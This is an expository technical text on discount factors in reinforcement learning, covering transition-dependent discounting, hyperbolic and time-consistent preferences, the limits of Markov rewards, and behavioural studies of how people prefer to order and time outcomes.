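*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) uses transition-dependent discount factors to describe two kinds of task in the same way. An *episodic* task, such as a game, ends and starts again, while a *continuing* task goes on indefinitely. The usual way to end an episode is to add an imaginary state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. White instead lets the agent move straight back to the start and gives that transition a discount factor of 0, so no extra state is needed.

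White tried different discount factors on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Each step incurs a penalty of 1, turning incurs a little more, and the penalty for turning doubles with the passenger on board. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi approached the passenger by the route with the smallest penalty, ended up badly placed for the rest of the trip, and scored −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it took account of the later turns and scored −7.7. In a third version, White attached the 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with a passenger, rather than to the pickup itself. The taxi then kept driving back to that point, because each return cut off the penalties for the remaining journey, and it never delivered anyone.

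A discount factor below 1 does not always mean that the agent minds delay. The factor of 0.1 in this example has little to do with impatience, because it shrinks the importance of everything after the pickup by the same amount whether the pickup comes at step 5 or step 500. A courier with a factor of 1 for waits and 0.5 for parcels also does not mind waiting, though it would rather deliver a leaflet before a parcel than after it.

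Bowling and colleagues point out that, with White's transition-dependent discounting, Temporal γ-indifference covers total, average and discounted reward, as well as episodic tasks, in which the discount factor repeatedly returns to 0.

Many practical tasks combine a constant discount factor with episodes that end. The factor in these tasks already varies, since it drops to 0 at the end of each episode.

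When every discount factor is 1, comparing total rewards can distinguish agents whose average rewards are equal. Suppose two couriers both earn an average of 2 per step in the long run, but one earns nothing in its first thousand steps. Their long-run averages are equal because a finite delay doesn't affect them. Their totals stay about 2,000 apart, so the rule that Bowling and colleagues use ranks the courier without the delay higher.

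### Reasonable preferences that a constant factor reverses

The walking example in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* shows that variable discount factors are more than a convenience. The agent has three paths and can only jump down, one level at a time. The table gives the utility that Pitis assigns to each plan, and that plan's value when we fit rewards to the plans with a constant γ of 0.9.

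| Plan | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, jump after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Stay in the middle for ever | 0 | −20 |

The last two values come from comparing plans that differ by one step of waiting. Staying in the middle for a step turns a plan worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. For a step on the high path, it must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. If repeated forever, these rewards have discounted sums of −20 and −30, so the agent now prefers the middle path to the high one.

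No other constant discount factor helps, because the reward for a middle step exceeds the reward for a high step by 10 − 10γ, which is positive whenever γ is below 1. Using different discount factors for high and middle steps solves the problem. If high steps have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, staying high for ever is worth 50, and if middle steps have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, staying in the middle is worth 0. These numbers also give the right values for the other plans.

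An agent with a constant discount factor may behave correctly in one situation and still have the wrong preferences. Pitis proves that, for any constant γ below 1, some reward function gives the best policy its true value and keeps it best. In the example, the agent with γ = 0.9 correctly jumps down as fast as it can. But if the low path were closed, the agent would jump to the middle and stay there, which is worth −2 under Pitis's variable factors, instead of staying high, which is worth 50.

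The factors above 1 that Pitis allows have no reading as a chance of survival. Epstein's framework excludes them, because endless repetition of such a transition would make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that the endless repetition may be impossible. Suppose the walker on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and the factor for a high step is 1.2. The plan of staying high as long as possible, then jumping down after a slip, has a value U that satisfies

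U = 25 + 1.2 × (½ U + ½ × 80)

This gives 182.5, which is finite because the walker is certain to slip eventually. Economists have used a similar approach. Stachurski and Zhang, as described by Benthall and Lujan (2026) in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, let the discount factor vary with the state and require it to be below 1 only on average over the long run.

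### Preference reversal

An agent could be offered a reward of 1 now or 1.1 one step later, or the same choice with both rewards delayed by a further year, or 365 steps. In choices like these, many people take the smaller reward when it is immediate but the larger one when both are far off.

An agent that satisfies Temporal γ-indifference cannot reverse its preference between two prospects when both are delayed in the same way. Putting the same transition t in front of both prospects only multiplies the difference between their values by γ(t), and a longer delay multiplies it by one such factor for each added transition. The difference keeps its sign as long as every factor is above 0. If any factor is 0, the agent becomes indifferent between the prospects rather than reversing its preference.

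For example, a courier with γ = 0.95 waits one step for a reward of 1.1 instead of taking a reward of 1 now, because 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. Delaying both rewards by a year shrinks the gap of 0.045 to less than a billionth, but the courier still prefers the larger reward. With γ = 0.9, the courier takes the reward of 1, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and delaying both rewards by a year does not change that choice. Under strict time-indifference, the delay would not shrink the gap.

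However, the two options must share the same transitions, not just the same number of steps. For example, the courier from the first section whose discount factor is 0.8 for a wait and 1 for a recharge prefers a job worth 10 to a job worth 9. After two waits, the first job is worth 6.4. After two recharges, each with a reward of −1, the second is worth 7. The courier now prefers the second job, and this reversal doesn't violate any of the conditions.

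*Hyperbolic discounting* does permit preferences to reverse when both rewards are delayed equally. In its simplest form, a reward n steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + n). The agent prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1.1 at the next step, because the later reward is worth only 0.55. If both are delayed by 365 steps, their values are 1/366 and 1.1/367, so the agent prefers the larger reward. The preference switches at a delay of nine steps, where both options are worth 0.1.

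No single factor for waiting can reproduce hyperbolic discounting. The first wait halves the value of an immediate reward, so γ(wait) would have to be ½. But adding one more wait before a reward that is already nine steps away reduces its value by only an eleventh, so γ(wait) would have to be 10/11. Temporal γ-indifference therefore excludes this way of caring about time, even though hyperbolic discounters and agents that satisfy Temporal γ-indifference both prefer earlier rewards.

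### Stationarity and time consistency

Accounts of preference reversal often conflate failures of stationarity with failures of time consistency. A person violates stationarity if, on the same day, they prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. They violate time consistency if they plan to wait for the 110 dollars but take the 100 once the thirty days have passed. The second failure does not follow from the first without an assumption about how the person's discounting changes as time passes.

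The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far off it is, an agent is sure to keep to its plan only if it discounts at a constant rate. Lattimore and Hutter restate the result for agents that act in discrete steps. Let d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on be the weights of rewards zero, one, two and more steps away. Rewards one, two and three steps away have weights d₁, d₂ and d₃, and one step later the same rewards have weights d₀, d₁ and d₂. The agent is sure to keep to its plan only if the new weights are a multiple of the old ones, so d₁/d₀, d₂/d₁ and d₃/d₂ must all be equal, as they are under constant discounting.

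Lattimore and Hutter then drop the assumption that only distance matters, and let the agent use a different set of weights at each age. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, at each age, its weights on the remaining steps are a multiple of the original weights. Many rules besides constant discounting meet this condition. For example, an agent with a fixed lifetime may give a weight of 1 to every step before a certain date and 0 to every step after it. Delaying two rewards equally can reverse the agent's choice by pushing the larger one past the date, but the agent has no reason to change its plans as the date approaches.

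The reverse case is also possible. Suppose the courier uses a constant discount factor of 0.95 per step today and will use 0.85 from tomorrow. On either day, delaying all rewards equally doesn't change its rankings. Today it plans to pass up a reward of 1 tomorrow for a reward of 1.1 one step later. Tomorrow it will value the 1.1 at 0.935, so it will take the 1 instead.

| Discount rule | Does a common delay preserve the ranking? | Does the best plan stay best? |
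|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Constant factor | Yes | Yes |
| Constant factor that changes with age | Yes | No |
| Fixed lifetime | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, counted from the agent's first step | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, counted from the present | No | No |

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, describe constant discounting as the case where two properties both hold. The first is that the discount from now to a later date is the product of the discounts over the two parts of the interval, which keeps plans consistent. The second is that the discount depends only on the length of the delay. If only the first holds, values can still be worked out step by step in the usual way, but the best action may depend on the date. If only the second holds, that method fails, and a designer must look for an equilibrium, a plan that the agent will have no reason to abandon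 at any later time.

Inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect ½ now, ⅔ at the next step, ¾ at the one after, and so on. An agent that always looks two steps ahead sees that it would get more by waiting one step, so it waits, then faces the same choice again and never collects anything. An agent with a constant γ of 0.9 waits twice and takes the ¾. An undiscounted agent has trouble here too, since every plan to collect is worse than the plan to collect one step later. Slight inconsistency does little harm, however. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by how much the discount weights change from one age to the next, so rounding errors in a constant discount are not dangerous.

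Time consistency does not imply Temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues treat the passing of time as the past becoming certain, and require that the best way to continue a possible history stay the same once that history has happened. They point out that this requirement already follows from independence. The customer who wants a delivery at exactly the third step therefore has consistent plans, yet violates Temporal γ-indifference. So Strotz's result favours constant discounting only for someone who already accepts that nothing but the length of the delay may matter.

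Even a consistent agent with no discount at all can appear to discount hyperbolically. Suppose the courier is equally likely to be a fragile model, with a 50% chance of breaking down at each step, or a sturdy one, with a 1% chance, and does not know which it is. Its chance of surviving the next step is about 75%, so it takes 1 now over 1.1 at the next step. If it is still working after ten steps, it is almost certainly sturdy, and its chance of surviving the next step is about 99%. So it plans to wait for the 1.1 if it faces the same choice then, and it will stick to that plan. Tannira and Bettencourt show that, in general, averaging over an uncertain hazard makes the discount rate fall with delay, and that one particular distribution of hazards gives exactly the simple hyperbolic curve.

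### Agents that discount hyperbolically

Engineers can build agents with other discounts if they give up a fixed rule of behaviour. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) presents learning methods that work with any discount that never rises with delay, and with various attitudes to risk. It illustrates the range of preferences with a grid in which an agent moves up or right towards one of six targets. Five give one of two rewards with equal probability, and the sixth always gives 20. More distant targets take more moves to reach, and the agent cannot speed up or slow down.

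Moghimi and colleagues combine two discounts with three attitudes to risk. The averse agents judge a gamble by a formula that gives extra weight to its bad outcomes. All six combinations lead to different targets:

| Attitude to risk | Constant discount, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discount |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Averse | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
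| More averse | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the neutral agent choose a nearer target and the two averse agents choose more distant ones. The hyperbolic weight falls steeply at first, which gives a neutral agent more reason to take a nearby gamble. The weight then flattens out, so an averse agent, which gets little from the risky targets nearby, loses less by going further for a safer payoff. Of the six criteria, only the neutral one with a constant discount ranks prospects by expected return in the sense of the Markov Reward Theorem.

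In this grid, the agent's position shows how many steps it has taken. In other environments, an agent can find itself in the same situation at different times, and a hyperbolic discounter may then need to act differently. Judged from step 0, the best plan chooses a reward of 1 over a reward of 1.1 if the choice comes immediately, and the reverse if it comes at step 365. A *stationary policy*, which assigns one rule of action to each situation whatever the time, cannot do both. Moghimi and colleagues criticise an earlier hyperbolic agent, by Fedus and colleagues (2019), for using a stationary policy. Their own agents take the time as an input and count delay from the first step, as in the fifth row of the earlier table. These agents keep the hyperbolic weights and still carry out their original plans. On a set of Atari video games, this version scored notably better than the stationary one.

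The method calculates backwards, so it needs a known last step. Over an endless future, the hyperbolic discount from one step to the next approaches 1, and the standard guarantee that the calculation converges no longer applies. In that case, Moghimi and colleagues use an approximation in which the agent follows its own preferences up to a planning horizon, then switches to a constant discount and risk neutrality. They prove a limit on the loss from this approximation.

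### Hurrying without impatience

All these results concern preferences, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to preferences. A strictly time-indifferent courier with a limited shift still hurries, because waiting uses up steps in which it could earn. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues work out how an agent should value a delayed reward if it maximises its average reward per unit of time and has no built-in preference for early rewards.

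Suppose a task takes 4 minutes and yields a reward of 4. Between tasks, the agent spends 3 minutes on other things and earns 0.7. It therefore earns 4.7 over the 7-minute cycle, or about 0.67 a minute. At that rate, 4 minutes of its time are worth about 2.69, so the task is worth the same to it as an immediate reward of 4 − 2.69 = 1.31. An observer who did not know about the rest of the cycle might conclude that the agent discounts reward by two thirds over 4 minutes.

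Sutlief and colleagues divide the cost of 2.69 into two parts. The agent could have earned 0.93 by spending the 4 minutes on its other activities, and this is the *opportunity cost*. The remaining 1.75, which they call the *apportionment cost*, arises because the task takes up a large share of the cycle. If the agent earns nothing outside the task, only the second part is left, and the value of a reward r that takes time T is

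r / (1 + T/S)

where S is the time spent outside the task in each cycle. This is a hyperbolic discount curve. When S is one step, it is the same curve as before, so the agent takes 1 at once over 1.1 a step later, and changes its mind when both options take more than nine steps longer.

Yet this agent satisfies Temporal γ-indifference with every factor equal to 1. The extra delay in this example recurs in every cycle, so it reduces the number of rewards the agent can collect. A single delay at the start would not change how the agent ranks the two options. Preference reversals in a repeated experiment therefore do not prove that an agent has hyperbolic preferences.

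Opportunity cost does not explain everything that animals and people do. Sutlief and colleagues report that animals are close to optimal when they accept or refuse a single offer, but take the smaller, earlier reward too often when they choose between two. They suggest that the animals underweight the time they spend outside the task. In the formula, that means using too small a value of S, which makes the discount too steep.

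Tannira and Bettencourt identify a similar ambiguity in one-off choices. In their rule, the agent waits as long as the reward grows at a faster rate than the agent discounts it. If a reward grows by the same amount at every step, an agent that discounts at 5% per step collects it at step 20. But an agent that discounts at 3% also collects at step 20 if the reward spoils at 2% per step, and so does an agent with no discount if the reward spoils at 5%.

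## Which goals about dates, order and variety are ruled out?

The Markov Reward Theorem implies that every reward-maximising agent has a utility satisfying u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h). Many ordinary goals about timing conflict with this equation, and a few lines of algebra can identify them. The conflicts follow from the equation itself, so a designer cannot avoid them by choosing different rewards or discounts.

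### A preferred date

Take again the customer who wants a parcel at exactly the third step. The courier has only one kind of waiting step and no clock, so every wait has the same reward and the same discount factor. Let vₙ be the value of delivering after n waits. Putting one more wait in front gives

vₙ₊₁ = r(wait) + γ(wait) vₙ

If we subtract the same equation for one wait fewer, the reward for waiting cancels:

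vₙ₊₁ − vₙ = γ(wait) (vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

Since γ(wait) is never negative, each extra wait moves the value in the same direction as the one before or leaves it unchanged, so the value cannot rise and then fall. The customer needs two waits to be better than either one or three, which no Markov reward can provide.

| Waits before delivery | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery worth 10, wait worth 0, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
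| Delivery worth 5, wait worth 1, γ = 0.9 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.95 | 6.36 |

The values in the second row rise only because the courier earns 1 for each wait. Two waits with no delivery are worth 1.9, so a delivery after two waits adds 4.05, less than the 5 it adds if made immediately. The same courier would make a delivery worth 20 immediately, because the total falls to 19 after one wait and 18.1 after two. A fixed reward for waiting can therefore make an agent delay small prizes and collect large ones immediately, but it cannot make an intermediate date the best one for any prize.

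Allowing discount factors above 1 does not help, because the argument only requires that γ(wait) is not negative. The argument does assume that the agent cannot tell one wait from another, and a clock would let it do so. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward functions for this reason, with robots and self-driving cars in mind.

People seem to have preferred dates. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now for a kiss from a film star of their choice, either immediately or after a delay of three hours to ten years. On average, they would pay more for a kiss in three days than for one immediately, in three hours or in a day. The price fell again for much longer delays.

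These prices are a good test of the equation. The price of a kiss in three days reflects the gap in value between waiting three days for a kiss and waiting three days for nothing. Under the equation, n waits multiply that gap by γⁿ, so the price should only fall or stay level. Differences between people cannot explain the peak, because an average of curves of the form γⁿ never has its highest point in the middle. However, the sample was small and the payments were hypothetical.

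Loewenstein's explanation is that people enjoy looking forward to a kiss, more so as the day approaches. Suppose the kiss is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9 per day, and anticipation is worth 3 on the day before, 2 two days before, 1 three days before and nothing earlier. The total value is then 10 for a kiss now, 12 for a kiss in one day, 12.8 in two days, 12.5 in three and 11.3 in four. The reward for a day of waiting depends here on how soon the kiss is due, whereas a Markov reward gives identical waits identical rewards.

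The equation also rules out goals for which the worst date falls in the middle. Loewenstein describes people who put off the dentist for as long as they can, but ask for the first available appointment once a reminder card arrives. Such a person prefers both a visit today and a visit in the distant future to a visit next month.

### Which of two events comes first

Now let the courier do two things, a and b, one straight after the other, with some history h to follow. Applying the equation twice gives the value of each order:

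u(a·b·h) = r(a) + γ(a) r(b) + γ(a) γ(b) u(h)

u(b·a·h) = r(b) + γ(b) r(a) + γ(b) γ(a) u(h)

The last terms are equal, so the future h makes no difference to the comparison. Rearranging the rest, the agent prefers a before b exactly when

r(a) (1 − γ(b)) > r(b) (1 − γ(a))

Under strict time-indifference both sides are 0, so the agent is indifferent to order. With a constant factor below 1, the condition reduces to r(a) > r(b), so the agent always puts the event with the higher reward first. We can sort any schedule from best event to worst by swapping neighbours one pair at a time. The agent therefore can't prefer to save the best event for last or to get an unpleasant one over with first. If γ is 0.9, "parcel, leaflet, recharge" is worth 10 + 1.8 − 0.81 = 10.99, while the reverse order is worth 8.9.

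Factors that depend on the transition allow more goals. Suppose the polite errand now gives a reward of 1 and has a factor of 0.9, while the rude one, which loses customers, gives a reward of 2 and still has a factor of 0.5. Polite then rude is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Rude then polite is worth 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The courier therefore chooses the rising sequence of rewards.

The courier leaves the rude errand until last because it does less damage when there is less left to earn, not because the rewards rise. If both errands had a factor of 0.9, the courier would do the better-paid one first, for a total of 2.9 instead of 2.8.

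When both factors are below 1, we can divide the condition by (1 − γ(a))(1 − γ(b)). The agent then puts a first if r(a)/(1 − γ(a)) is greater than r(b)/(1 − γ(b)). Each ratio is what the event would be worth if it repeated for ever, which is 10 for the polite errand and 4 for the rude one. The events therefore have a fixed ranking. Earlier events can shrink the difference between the two orders but not reverse it, and later events do not affect it. A courier that puts the polite errand before the rude one in the morning must also do so in the afternoon, whether the next job is large or small.

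This holds for neighbouring events. But if three waits with a factor of 0.9 and no reward come between the two errands, the courier prefers to start with the rude one, by 2.36 to 2.31, because starting with the polite one also means a long delay before the larger payment.

Some preferences about order are impossible unless a factor exceeds 1. Suppose a is worse than nothing, such as a recharge, and b is better than nothing, such as a parcel. If no factor exceeds 1, the left side of the condition is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0, so the agent never strictly prefers the recharge first. With a constant factor of 1.1, "recharge, parcel" is worth 10 and "parcel, recharge" is worth 8.9, but this agent would put the worst event first every time.

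The order condition also determines which preferences about dates are possible in a shift of fixed length. Suppose the courier must fill four steps with one delivery and three waits. Moving the delivery one step later swaps it with a wait, which cannot be an improvement at one point in the shift and a loss at another. The third step can therefore never be the single best time to deliver.

### Saving the best for last

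Psychologists have found that many people like the orders that a discounting agent must reject. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 52 visitors to a Chicago science museum to rate, from 1 to 10, all 30 possible orders of five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring.

| Order of the weekends | Average rating |
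|---|---|
| Very enjoyable, moderate, moderate, boring, boring | 3.32 |
| Boring, boring, moderate, moderate, very enjoyable | 6.11 |
| Moderate, boring, moderate, boring, very enjoyable | 7.32 |

An undiscounted agent would rate all 30 orders equally, and an agent with a constant discount factor below 1 would rate the first row highest. The first row had the lowest average rating of the 30, and the last row had the highest.

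Loewenstein and Prelec also fitted a constant discount factor to each person's ratings. The best-fitting factor was above 1 for 65% of the visitors, and the mean was 1.23. The average correlation between fitted and actual ratings was 0.38, but it dropped to 0.08 when they limited the factor to 1 or less, as Temporal γ-indifference does. So part of the conflict comes only from the upper limit on γ. Even without the limit, a constant factor fitted less well than a formula that rewards both improvement and even spacing, which had a correlation of 0.52.

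Loewenstein and Prelec also asked about getting something unpleasant over with. They asked 48 museum visitors to schedule two weekends away, one with friends and one with an irritating aunt who cooks terribly. When the trips fell on this weekend and the next, 43 of the 48 put the aunt first. When both trips were half a year away and a week apart, 40 did. If a weekend with the aunt is worse than nothing and a weekend with friends is better than nothing, no discount factor between 0 and 1 allows this choice.

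When one trip was this weekend and the other was 26 weeks later, only 25 of the 48 visitors put the aunt first. Loewenstein and Prelec compare the two events to magnets, which turn around only when they are close together. This fits some of the visitors better than the group, since a bare majority still put the aunt first. The totals imply that at least 10 visitors put the aunt first in both close pairs and the friends first in the distant one.

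Other results are weaker evidence against the equation than they first appear. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard students about dinner at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two when it was the only dinner offered. When they were offered one dinner in each month, 57% wanted the Greek dinner first. No constant factor fits both majorities. But the equation gives both answers if the Greek dinner has the numbers of the polite errand, the French dinner has those of the rude one, and a month of waiting has a factor of 0.9 and no reward. A French dinner is then worth 2 now and 1.8 a month later, while Greek then French is worth 2.8 and French then Greek is worth 2.5.

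Loewenstein and Prelec saw the same shift when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home on most evenings, so the two questions offered almost the same pair of histories in different words. An agent that ranks histories cannot give opposite answers to them, whatever its utility function. The students' answers are therefore evidence about the effect of wording, but little evidence about any stable goal.

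Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, found that people's answers depend heavily on how they are asked. They told 242 people in Boston about a study in which volunteers would eat three fluid ounces of ketchup. Some chose when to eat it, and 81% of these chose the same day over the next day or three months later. Others named the payment they would need for each date, and only 14% of these asked for less to eat it the same day than later. In a question about two payments, only 4 of 181 students gave an answer consistent with a preference for improvement, which would have meant accepting a smaller total.

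Many people still preferred early pain when they could build their own sequences. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 90 students at MIT to spread 20 severe headaches over five years. The students put an average of 7.8 in the first year and 2.4 in the last, and 56% made a sequence that improved over time, while 12% made one that got worse. With massages, 61% chose an even spread. Among 100 people waiting for jury duty, who had 30 headaches to place over eight years, 34% made improving sequences and 27% made worsening ones. The share of people who want the worst over with therefore depends on the group and the question.

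### Doing something different the second time

Goals about variety also conflict with the equation, because they make the value of an action depend on earlier actions. Abel, Dabney and their co-authors studied this problem in their 2021 work on Markov rewards. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They proved that each way allows tasks that no Markov reward can express.

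Abel and colleagues' main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one of the states. For instance, suppose the courier passes two junctions, can turn left or right at each, and must make one left turn and one right turn. "Left, right" and "right, left" are then good histories, and "left, left" and "right, right" are bad. They call the problem *entailment*, because the values of the good histories entail something about those of the bad ones.

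This task violates memorylessness. If the courier turned left at the first junction, it must prefer right to left at the second, and if it turned right, it must prefer left to right. By memorylessness, it must also have both of these preferences at the second junction when there is no past, which is impossible because they contradict each other.

Temporal γ-indifference also rules out the task. A first turn multiplies the gap between the two second turns by a factor of at least 0, so it cannot reverse which one is better. A factor of 0 would make the courier indifferent at the second junction, but the task requires a strict preference. Bowling and colleagues also trace the failure to this axiom, but their short argument considers only one of the two possible first actions. A courier that always prefers right at the second junction would pass that test after a left turn, so the contradiction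 appears only when we compare both first turns.

The same problem arises if we specify the task as a set of acceptable policies. If "left, right" and "right, left" are both optimal, then either turn is optimal at either junction, so every combination of turns is optimal. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions would not help. In their larger example, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must then keep moving in it. If the agent observes only its position, a reward that makes all four directions equally good at every square makes zigzagging just as good.

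A designer can express some related tasks by giving up exact ties between acceptable histories. Suppose the courier must turn left at least once. A reward of 1 for each left turn ranks the three acceptable histories, with totals of 2, 1 and 1, above "right, right", with a total of 0. But the courier then prefers two left turns to one, although the customer does not care. Any reward that makes the three acceptable histories equal also makes "right, right" equal to them. Giving up ties does not help with the task of turning left exactly once, because the proof above does not rely on them.

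These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether some Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies in a set differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, so a designer can test a particular task in advance.

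Abel and colleagues call their second counterexample the *steady-state* case. Suppose the courier's owner accepts only the policy of turning right at the first junction and left at the harbour. A courier that turns right at the first junction never reaches the harbour, so a policy of turning right at both places produces the same histories, yet the owner rejects it. Every utility function over histories, even one that depends on the whole past, assigns the two policies the same value, so the difficulty has nothing to do with memory or timing. Bowling and colleagues point out that this owner violates their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce. Unlike the one-left-turn customer, who cares about what the courier does, the owner cares about what it would have done.

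Some researchers drop memorylessness altogether. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences separately for each history, so an agent can value the same plan differently after a traumatic history than after an elating one.

### Spreading good things out

A person who likes variety may want good things spaced out. Under the rule for neighbouring events, however, an alternating schedule can never be the agent's single best arrangement of a given set of events. In the schedule "parcel, wait, parcel, wait", if the courier prefers a parcel before a wait, moving the second parcel ahead of the first wait improves the schedule or leaves it equally good. If it prefers a wait before a parcel, moving the first wait to the start has the same effect. In the museum study, by contrast, the order with the highest average rating alternated moderate and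 boring weekends before the best one.

More direct evidence comes from a question that Loewenstein put to 37 undergraduates in his 1987 work. They chose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | This weekend | Next weekend | Weekend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | French restaurant | Home | Home |
| B | Home | French restaurant | Home |
| C | French restaurant | Home | Lobster dinner |
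| D | Home | French restaurant | Lobster dinner |

The two choices differ only in the third weekend, which is the same for both options within each choice. That shared weekend cancels when an agent compares the two orders, so an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. Yet 84% of the students chose B over A, and 57% chose C over D. (Loewenstein and Prelec later printed 54%, a difference of one student.) At least 14 of the 37 must therefore have chosen both B and C, a pattern that no combination of reward and discount factors can reproduce.

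To test whether people simply like or dislike changes from one weekend to the next, Loewenstein and Prelec put extra weekends at home between the dinners and asked 51 museum visitors to choose. The results were much the same, with 88% choosing the new version of B and 51% the new version of C. At least 20 people must have chosen both, and preferences about neighbouring weekends cannot explain their choices.

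The formula that Loewenstein and Prelec propose starts with total enjoyment. After each weekend except the last, it compares the enjoyment so far with what an even spread would have given. It adds a bonus for any shortfall, since that enjoyment is still to come, and subtracts at the same rate for any excess. It also subtracts a penalty for unevenness when there is a gap in either direction. Let the French dinner be worth 1, the lobster 2 and home 0. With a bonus rate of 0.1 and a penalty rate of 0.2, A is worth 0.7 and B 0.87, while C is worth 2.9 and D 2.8. The formula therefore gives the choices of B over A and C over D, but it gives both only when the penalty rate exceeds the bonus rate. Loewenstein and Prelec had expected the bonus rate to be higher, as it was for 22 of the 52 people in their rating study, so the formula predicts that those 22 would choose D.

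In a second rating study, 57 visitors rated two sets of sequences. Loewenstein and Prelec picked out sequences that differed only in one weekend, which was boring in one set and very enjoyable in the other. They checked whether this difference changed how people ranked the arrangements of the other four weekends. Of 36 comparisons, 29 shifted in the direction their formula predicted, including 13 of the 14 statistically significant ones.

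A constant discount factor requires the ranking to stay the same whichever weekend changes. Transition-dependent factors require this only when the first or last weekend changes. Changing the last weekend should not affect the ranking because the other four weekends always contain the same events (one very enjoyable, two moderate and one boring), so their combined discount is the same in any order. But the ranking did shift when the last weekend changed (p < 0.003), which counts against the equation in its most general form. Changing the first weekend tests memorylessness, because it gives the same four weekends a different past. That change did not shift the ranking significantly (p < 0.14). The study is therefore better evidence that people's preferred order depends on what comes afterwards than that it depends on what came before.

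## Can the agent dislike not knowing when a reward will come?

A customer who must stay home to receive a parcel may prefer delivery in exactly five days to a coin toss between delivery today and delivery in ten days. The average delay is the same, but the customer dislikes *timing risk*, the uncertainty about when a known prize will arrive. Economists call a gamble with a fixed prize and a random date a *time lottery*.

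Suppose the courier can either have a prize of 100 at step 5, after five waits, or let a coin toss decide between step 0 and step 10. With γ = 0.9, the certain date is worth 100 × 0.9⁵ = 59.0. The coin toss is worth half of 100 plus half of 34.9, or 67.4, so the courier prefers the uncertain date. With γ = 1, both options are worth 100 and the courier is indifferent. The courier doesn't share the customer's dislike of uncertain timing at either value of γ.

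### Why impatience favours an uncertain date

A constant discount factor of 0.9 removes a tenth of the remaining value at each step, so each further step of delay reduces the value by less than the one before. Moving the prize from step 5 to step 0 gains 41.0, while moving it to step 10 loses only 24.2. A curve that falls more and more gently is *convex*, and on a convex curve the average of two values is at least as high as the value at the average date. A courier that doesn't discount but has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step would also choose the coin toss between steps 0 and 10, because it gives the courier a better chance of lasting until the prize arrives.

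The argument covers every Markov reward if the courier has one kind of waiting step. As the previous section showed, each extra wait then changes the prize's value by γ(wait) times the previous change. If the courier wants the prize sooner, all these changes are losses, and they never grow because γ(wait) is at most 1. The courier can therefore like timing risk or be indifferent to it, but not averse to it. Adding a penalty for each wait doesn't change this. With a reward of −3 per wait and γ(wait) = 1, the prize is worth 100, 85 and 70 at steps 0, 5 and 10. Since 85 is the average of 100 and 70, the courier is indifferent between getting the prize at step 5 and an even chance of getting it at step 0 or step 10.

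The argument works only if the courier wants the prize sooner. The courier that earned 1 for each wait valued a delivery at 5 after no waits, 5.5 after one and 5.95 after two. It preferred one certain wait (5.5) to a coin toss between none and two (5.475), but it also preferred to deliver later.

The argument also needs the upper limit on γ. With a reward of −1 per wait and a factor of 1.1, a prize of 5 is worth 5, 4.5 and 3.95. This courier wants the prize soon and prefers the certain date, by 4.5 to 4.475. (The preference for an early date holds only for prizes below 10. Larger ones gain value with each wait.)

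Finally, an agent can show apparent aversion to uncertain timing when its waiting steps differ in kind. Suppose every delay begins with five steps of repairs, which have a factor of 1, and continues with idle waits, which have a factor of 0.9. The prize is then worth 100 at steps 0 and 5 but 59.0 at step 10, so the courier values a certain prize at step 5 at 100 and a coin toss between steps 0 and 10 at 79.5. The courier minds the chance of idling, and would be indifferent if repairs filled all ten steps.

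Hyperbolic discounting produces a stronger preference for uncertain dates than constant discounting does, because its curve is also convex and is steeper at the start. Under hyperbolic discounting, the certain date is worth 16.7 and the coin toss 54.5. A deadline has the opposite effect. An agent that gives full weight to rewards up to step 8 and none to later ones values the certain date at 100 and the coin toss at 50.

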